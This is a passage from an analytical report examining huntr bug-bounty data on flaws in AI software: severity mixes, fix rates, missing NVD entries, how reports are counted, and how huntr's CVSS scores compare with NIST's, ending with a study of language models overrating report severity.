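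Older bounty reports are a better comparison. Ayala, Tung and Garcia (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports*, studied 4,033 reports on open-source software from huntr and HackerOne. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, sampled 240 huntr reports from 2020 to March 2024, preserving the original mix of severities. The table also includes a public tracker's count of the 758 CVE records that huntr had issued by June 2026.

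| Reports or records | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI software, to February 2025 (Ayala and Garcia) | 24% | 49% | 26% | 2% |
| huntr's CVE records, 2023 to June 2026 | 20% | 49% | 31% for both | – |
| All open-source software (Ayala and colleagues) | 9% | 34% | 44% | 12% |
| huntr reports, 2020 to March 2024 (Feng and colleagues) | 18% | 32% | 39% | 10% |

The AI reports have higher severity scores partly because the mix of flaws is different, so the scores don't necessarily mean that AI software is less safe. Cross-site scripting, which usually scores Medium, made up 20% of the older reports with CVE numbers that Ayala and colleagues read closely. If a fifth of all the older reports were Medium scripting flaws, leaving them out would raise the share rated High or Critical from 43% to 54%.

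huntr's rules probably account for more of the difference. Marking reports with little practical effect as informational, and offering more for harm to models, would both remove Low flaws from the data even if the software had as many as before.

### Are flaws in AI software harder to fix?

Ayala and Garcia's most striking result is that 49.5% of the AI flaws with a severity rating had not been fixed after publication, compared with 0.3% of flaws in other software. The 0.3% comes from the abstract, which gives 99.7% as fixed. The poster gives 0.03% as unfixed, presumably by mistake.

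Ayala and Garcia take this as a sign that flaws in AI software are more complex to repair. Ayala also calls these flaws "harder to fix" in the summary of a conference talk. But huntr's publication rules seem to have changed between the two periods, which could account for most of the gap.

In the AI period, huntr published a report after 90 days by default, whether or not the flaw had been fixed. Ayala, Tung and Garcia write that in the earlier period, outsiders could not see a reported flaw until the maintainers had supplied a fix. Almost every older report that a researcher could collect was therefore about a flaw that had already been fixed.

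Suppose researchers report 1,000 valid flaws in each period, and maintainers fix half within 90 days and never fix the rest. Under the older rule, huntr publishes only the 500 reports of fixed flaws. Under the newer rule, it publishes all 1,000. The published fix rate falls from 100% to 50%, although maintainers fixed the same number of flaws in both periods.

Ayala and Garcia's figures on speed have the same problem. The average AI report took 85.7 days from submission to publication, and 81.5% took between one and three months. They call this "review turnaround time", but a report that huntr publishes automatically on day 90 counts as 90 days even if the maintainer fixed the flaw on day 2. About half of the older reports with CVE numbers were resolved within two weeks, compared with about 2% of the AI reports, but that difference may also come largely from the publication schedule.

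A rule that hid unfixed flaws is a more likely explanation for the 99.7% fix rate in the older data than payments for repairs, which were too small to persuade many people to write a patch. Ayala and colleagues found that the average bounty for fixing a flaw with a CVE number was $4.95, and many reports offered nothing.

The figure of 49.5% may be too high, because a flaw that maintainers fixed without telling huntr could still appear unfixed. It is also unclear how Ayala and Garcia treated duplicates. On huntr's pages, a duplicate can keep its severity rating, but nobody would normally record a second fix for it.

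*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) examined flaws in the packages that language-model projects depend on. Developers fixed 68.9% of these flaws before disclosure and 28% afterwards, leaving 3.1% unfixed. The median time for the later fixes was 25 days. Some of the packages are general libraries with many users, and their developers may have more time and help than the maintainers of a small chat interface.

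The share of flaws left unfixed is zero on Protect AI's later lists, 3.1% for the packages and 49.5% on huntr. The figures cover different software and differ in when a flaw became public and entered the data, so they don't isolate the effect of AI.

The repairs described earlier also give little reason to think that AI makes flaws harder to fix. A few were hard, such as replacing pickle throughout SGLang, but most of the common types of flaw have standard fixes that web developers have used for years. Maintainers of AI software may still be slower, because many of the projects are young, change quickly and depend on volunteers. Testing this would require every valid report from both periods, including unpublished ones, and the date of each fix.

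Even without the comparison, the 49.5% figure suggests that when huntr published a flaw in AI software along with a demonstration of the attack, users often had no fix to install.

### CVE numbers missing from the NVD

Ayala and Garcia also found that 44.4% of the CVE numbers assigned to AI flaws in their data were missing from the NVD. In the older data, only 24 of 1,647 bounty reports with CVE numbers (1.5%) had no NVD entry.

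They partly blame NIST, which they say stopped taking in CVE records in 2024. NIST's work did slow. It regularly compared huntr's choice of CWE categories with its own, but NVD's *Audit History for huntr.dev* shows no comparisons between 14 February and 19 July 2024. But the slowdown mainly explains why records lacked NIST's analysis, since the NVD normally lists a record even before an analyst has looked at it.

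huntr may have been responsible for more of the gap. A CNA can assign a number months before it publishes the record, and until then the NVD has nothing to list. When Ayala and colleagues asked MITRE about 47 missing numbers in the older data, they learned that about two-thirds were waiting for the responsible CNA to publish. Several of huntr's records with 2024 numbers, including CVE-2024-8400 and CVE-2024-10650, likewise came out only in 2025. Ayala and Garcia stopped collecting in February of that year, so some of their missing records probably appeared later.

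A delay in completing a CVE record can leave many people unprotected. CVE-2021-3902 was a Critical flaw in dompdf, a program that turns web pages into PDF files. Two years after the report, its CVE record was still empty, so GitHub had no advisory it could use to alert projects that used dompdf. Ayala, Tung and Garcia found that 61 of 100 popular projects that depended on dompdf still allowed a vulnerable version.

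### Counting huntr's CVE records

According to the public tracker, huntr issued 758 CVE records, most often for Lunary, LoLLMs and the document-chat program AnythingLLM. Cross-site scripting was the most common type of flaw, followed by path traversal and SSRF.

The tracker's rankings are rough because it lists some products under more than one name. It counts "lunary" and "lunary-ai/lunary" as separate products, and it also lists LoLLMs more than once. Its total of 105 software suppliers is too high for the same reason, and it counts pip, the tool that installs Python packages, as a supplier.

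Merging the names gives a better idea of Lunary's share of huntr's records. The Scaner-VS catalogue, from a vendor of vulnerability scanners, lists 69 CVE records for Lunary, with 9 rated Critical, 32 High and 28 Medium. If huntr issued all 69, they make up about 9% of its records. That is a large share for one logging tool, though much smaller than ChuanhuChatGPT's 53% of the October list.

Overlapping types of flaw also need merging. The tracker's four most common CWE numbers include both CWE-22, the general category for path traversal, and CWE-29, which covers one way of writing the path. Together they might outnumber cross-site scripting. Path traversal is therefore near the top of both large counts, however the flaws are counted, but the rank of cross-site scripting is less certain. It is first in the tracker's count and fifth in Ayala and Garcia's, which covers an earlier period and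 includes reports that never received a CVE number.

Merging by name can also cause errors. GitLab's *CVE-2024-6867* (2024) concerned a flaw in Lunary's server but named the `lunary` package for JavaScript, which comes from a different repository. Before the advisory was withdrawn, a scanner that relied on it could have warned developers who used only the JavaScript package and missed schools that ran the vulnerable server.

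### Two other ways to collect flaws

Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, started from the software rather than from bounty reports. They identified 13,486 packages related to language models on PyPI and on npm, the equivalent site for JavaScript. They then searched for known flaws in those packages:

| Step | huntr | GitHub's advisories | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|
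| Records collected | 1,788 | 567 | 4,796 |
| Removed as duplicates | 387 | 23 | 2,330 |
| Removed as unrelated | 1,253 | 520 | 2,458 |
| Kept | 148 | 24 | 8 |

huntr supplied 148 of the 180 remaining flaws, or 82%. This seems to show that huntr found most of the known flaws in language-model software, but the method favoured it. If a flaw appeared in more than one source, Hu and colleagues kept huntr's version because it included a demonstration and details of the fix. A flaw with an entry in both huntr and the NVD therefore counted only for huntr.

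Their study measures how many other packages depend on the faulty one, which the bounty counts leave out. More than 1,300 packages depend directly or indirectly on Hugging Face's Transformers library. A flaw there could matter far more than one in a chat interface that no other software uses, but each counts as one report. The dependency figure is an upper limit on how many packages a flaw could affect, since a package can depend on Transformers without using the faulty part.

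Other researchers have searched developers' discussions on GitHub and Hugging Face. Using a classifier that combined keywords with a language model, they found 312,868 posts related to security and closely read a sample of 753. A post may be a question, a complaint or a repeat comment on a known problem, so the total number of posts is not comparable to the number of huntr's CVE records, which is over 400 times smaller.

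### Why a count of reports is not a rate of flaws

To compare how safe two programs are, one would like to know how many flaws each contains. The number of published reports also depends on how hard people looked and which reports the platform accepted:

Published reports = flaws in the program × share that researchers find × share that the platform accepts and publishes

Suppose program A has 100 flaws, and researchers who take little interest in it find 5% of them. Program B has 20 flaws, and a determined group finds half. If the platform publishes 80% of the findings in each case, A has 4 published reports and B has 8, so B appears to have twice as many flaws as A when it has a fifth as many.

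The size of bounties also affects how many flaws researchers report. huntr offered up to $1,500 for a flaw in an open-source project and up to $3,000 for one in a model file format, so a researcher who could work on either had a reason to choose model files. That would reduce the number of reports about programs like Lunary without making those programs safer.

Some flaws are also easier to prove. Ayala, Tung and Garcia read 250 bounty reports that had received CVE numbers. When a report's main evidence was a video or screenshots, 55% of maintainers either made no comment or only thanked the researcher, compared with 21% when it was a specially made input file. Cross-site scripting is easy to show on a screen, so it may make up a larger share of CVE records than of the flaws in the software.

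Changes in researchers' tools can make the number of reports rise or fall. Wordfence, a company that protects WordPress websites and runs a bug-bounty programme, began asking researchers in late November 2025 whether they had used AI. The share who said yes rose from 16% in the first full week to about 66%, according to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026). If AI lets each researcher test more code, the number of reports could double in a year even if the software did not change.

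Duplicates make a simple count of submissions even less useful. In May 2026, huntr's *mlflow / mlflow* page showed 31 recent reports. Twenty-four were duplicates, three were not applicable, and the researchers had closed the other four themselves. None was a new valid flaw, although 12 of the duplicates were rated Critical. This sample may exaggerate the problem, because huntr kept valid new reports private for up to 90 days.

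Duplicates can, however, help estimate how many flaws remain. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one researcher finds 20 flaws in a program and another, working independently, finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second researcher found half of the first one's flaws, so those 15 are probably about half of all the flaws such a search can find. The estimated total is therefore 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the two have found 25, which leaves about 5.

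By this reasoning, the many duplicates for MLflow suggest that few easily found flaws were left. But the method assumes that researchers search independently, and on huntr they clearly did not. Three people reported the same unsafe handling of a model's path in one function. Another three reported ways around the fix for an earlier flaw, CVE-2025-15379. The researchers may have been reading the same public reports or using similar AI tools. If everyone searches the same part of a program, nearly all their findings will overlap, even if the rest of the code has many flaws that nobody has looked for.

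In the best available counts, two types of flaw, path traversal and missing permission checks, come up repeatedly across many projects and several collections of reports. The counts do not provide enough evidence to rank projects by safety.

### Do bounty platforms inflate severity?

huntr scored the LocalAI timing attack and several Lunary flaws higher than NIST did, and its researchers had a financial reason to exaggerate. A few cases cannot show whether huntr's scores are generally too high, but NIST has compared the two sets of scores systematically.

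According to NVD's *How We Assess Acceptance Levels*, NIST takes the 40 records a CNA most recently scored or updated and compares each of the eight CVSS judgments with its own analysts' choices, for a total of 320 comparisons. A CNA needs 70% agreement for the middle of three levels and 95% for the top one.

On 4 November 2024 huntr agreed with NIST on 239 of the 320 judgments, or 74.7%, according to NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for huntr.dev as of 11/04/2024* (2024). Only 7 of the 40 records matched completely. Sorting the 81 disagreements by direction gives this table:

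| Judgment | huntr chose the more severe value | NIST chose the more severe value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 0 | 0 |
| Attack complexity | 0 | 3 |
| Privileges required | 2 | 8 |
| User interaction | 8 | 0 |
| Scope | 4 | 11 |
| Confidentiality | 10 | 5 |
| Integrity | 6 | 8 |
| Availability | 9 | 7 |
| All | 39 | 42 |

The disagreements go almost equally in both directions. On privileges, huntr was usually more cautious than NIST, the opposite of the pattern in the Lunary records. In all eight disagreements about user interaction, NIST also decided that the scope changed, while huntr did not. NIST typically scores cross-site scripting this way, where a victim has to open a page and the harm moves from the server to the victim's browser. The two organisations were probably following different conventions for this type of flaw.

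Putting the judgments into the CVSS formula gives similar results. huntr's score is higher for 15 of the 40 flaws, NIST's is higher for 17, and the two are equal for 8. Their averages differ by less than a tenth of a point. But the two scores for an individual flaw differ by about 1.4 points on average, and for 18 flaws they fall into different severity bands. The largest gap is for CVE-2023-1753, which scores 5.5 with huntr's judgments and 9.8 with NIST's.

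These records show a lot of inconsistency in scoring but no general inflation by huntr. They are not ideal evidence about AI software, because only five have 2024 numbers and most of the others date from before huntr limited itself to AI. Of the five with 2024 numbers, NIST's score is higher for two, huntr's is higher for one, and the scores are the same for two.

Agreement was about the same in an earlier comparison, when huntr still covered all open-source software. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for huntr.dev as of 07/19/2023* (2023) gives 74.4% for 20 records. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 07/10/2026* (2026) gives 79.5% for 22 records. With so few records, the five-point difference may be due to chance.

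NIST's scores are sometimes wrong too. Its analysts work mainly from the CVE description and the public pages it links to, so they may know less about a flaw than the person who found it. Even when both organisations give the same score, it can be wrong. One of the seven complete matches is CVE-2024-4146, the Lunary flaw that both scored as though the attacker needed no account.

Feng, Li and Zhang found the same mixture when they compared huntr's and the NVD's scores for four reports. The NVD's score was the same for one report, higher for another, slightly lower for a third and much lower for the fourth, in which a website let users change their email address without entering a password. huntr gave that flaw 8.1 and the NVD gave it 3.5. huntr assumed that an attacker would then take over the account, which the researcher who reported the flaw had not claimed.

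The way people write reports can lead to exaggerated severity scores. For example, a researcher might show that an attack overwrites a file, then add that an attacker "could" use this to run code and steal data. A CVSS score should reflect the impact that the report supports, but a reader can easily score the worst possibility it mentions.

Feng and colleagues tested whether language models make this mistake by asking eight of them to score the 240 huntr reports. With every set of instructions, the models scored at least 45% of the reports higher than huntr and the maintainers had agreed. The best result put 49.6% of reports in the right severity band, while answering "Medium" every time would have been right for 39%. When the prompt included an example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low flaws. Feng and colleagues suggest that one plausible way to cause serious harm is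 enough for a high score, while a low score requires confidence that no such way exists, and reports rarely include evidence for that.

The eight models, which include GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now old. Feng and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 5.5, which is much newer, on the four reports. For the email flaw, it too assumed an account takeover and gave a score of 6.1. When they gave it a version of the report that separated what the researcher had demonstrated from what the researcher claimed could follow, the score fell to 4.2. A bounty platform could ask researchers to write their reports that way, though someone paid by severity could still exaggerate what they had demonstrated.
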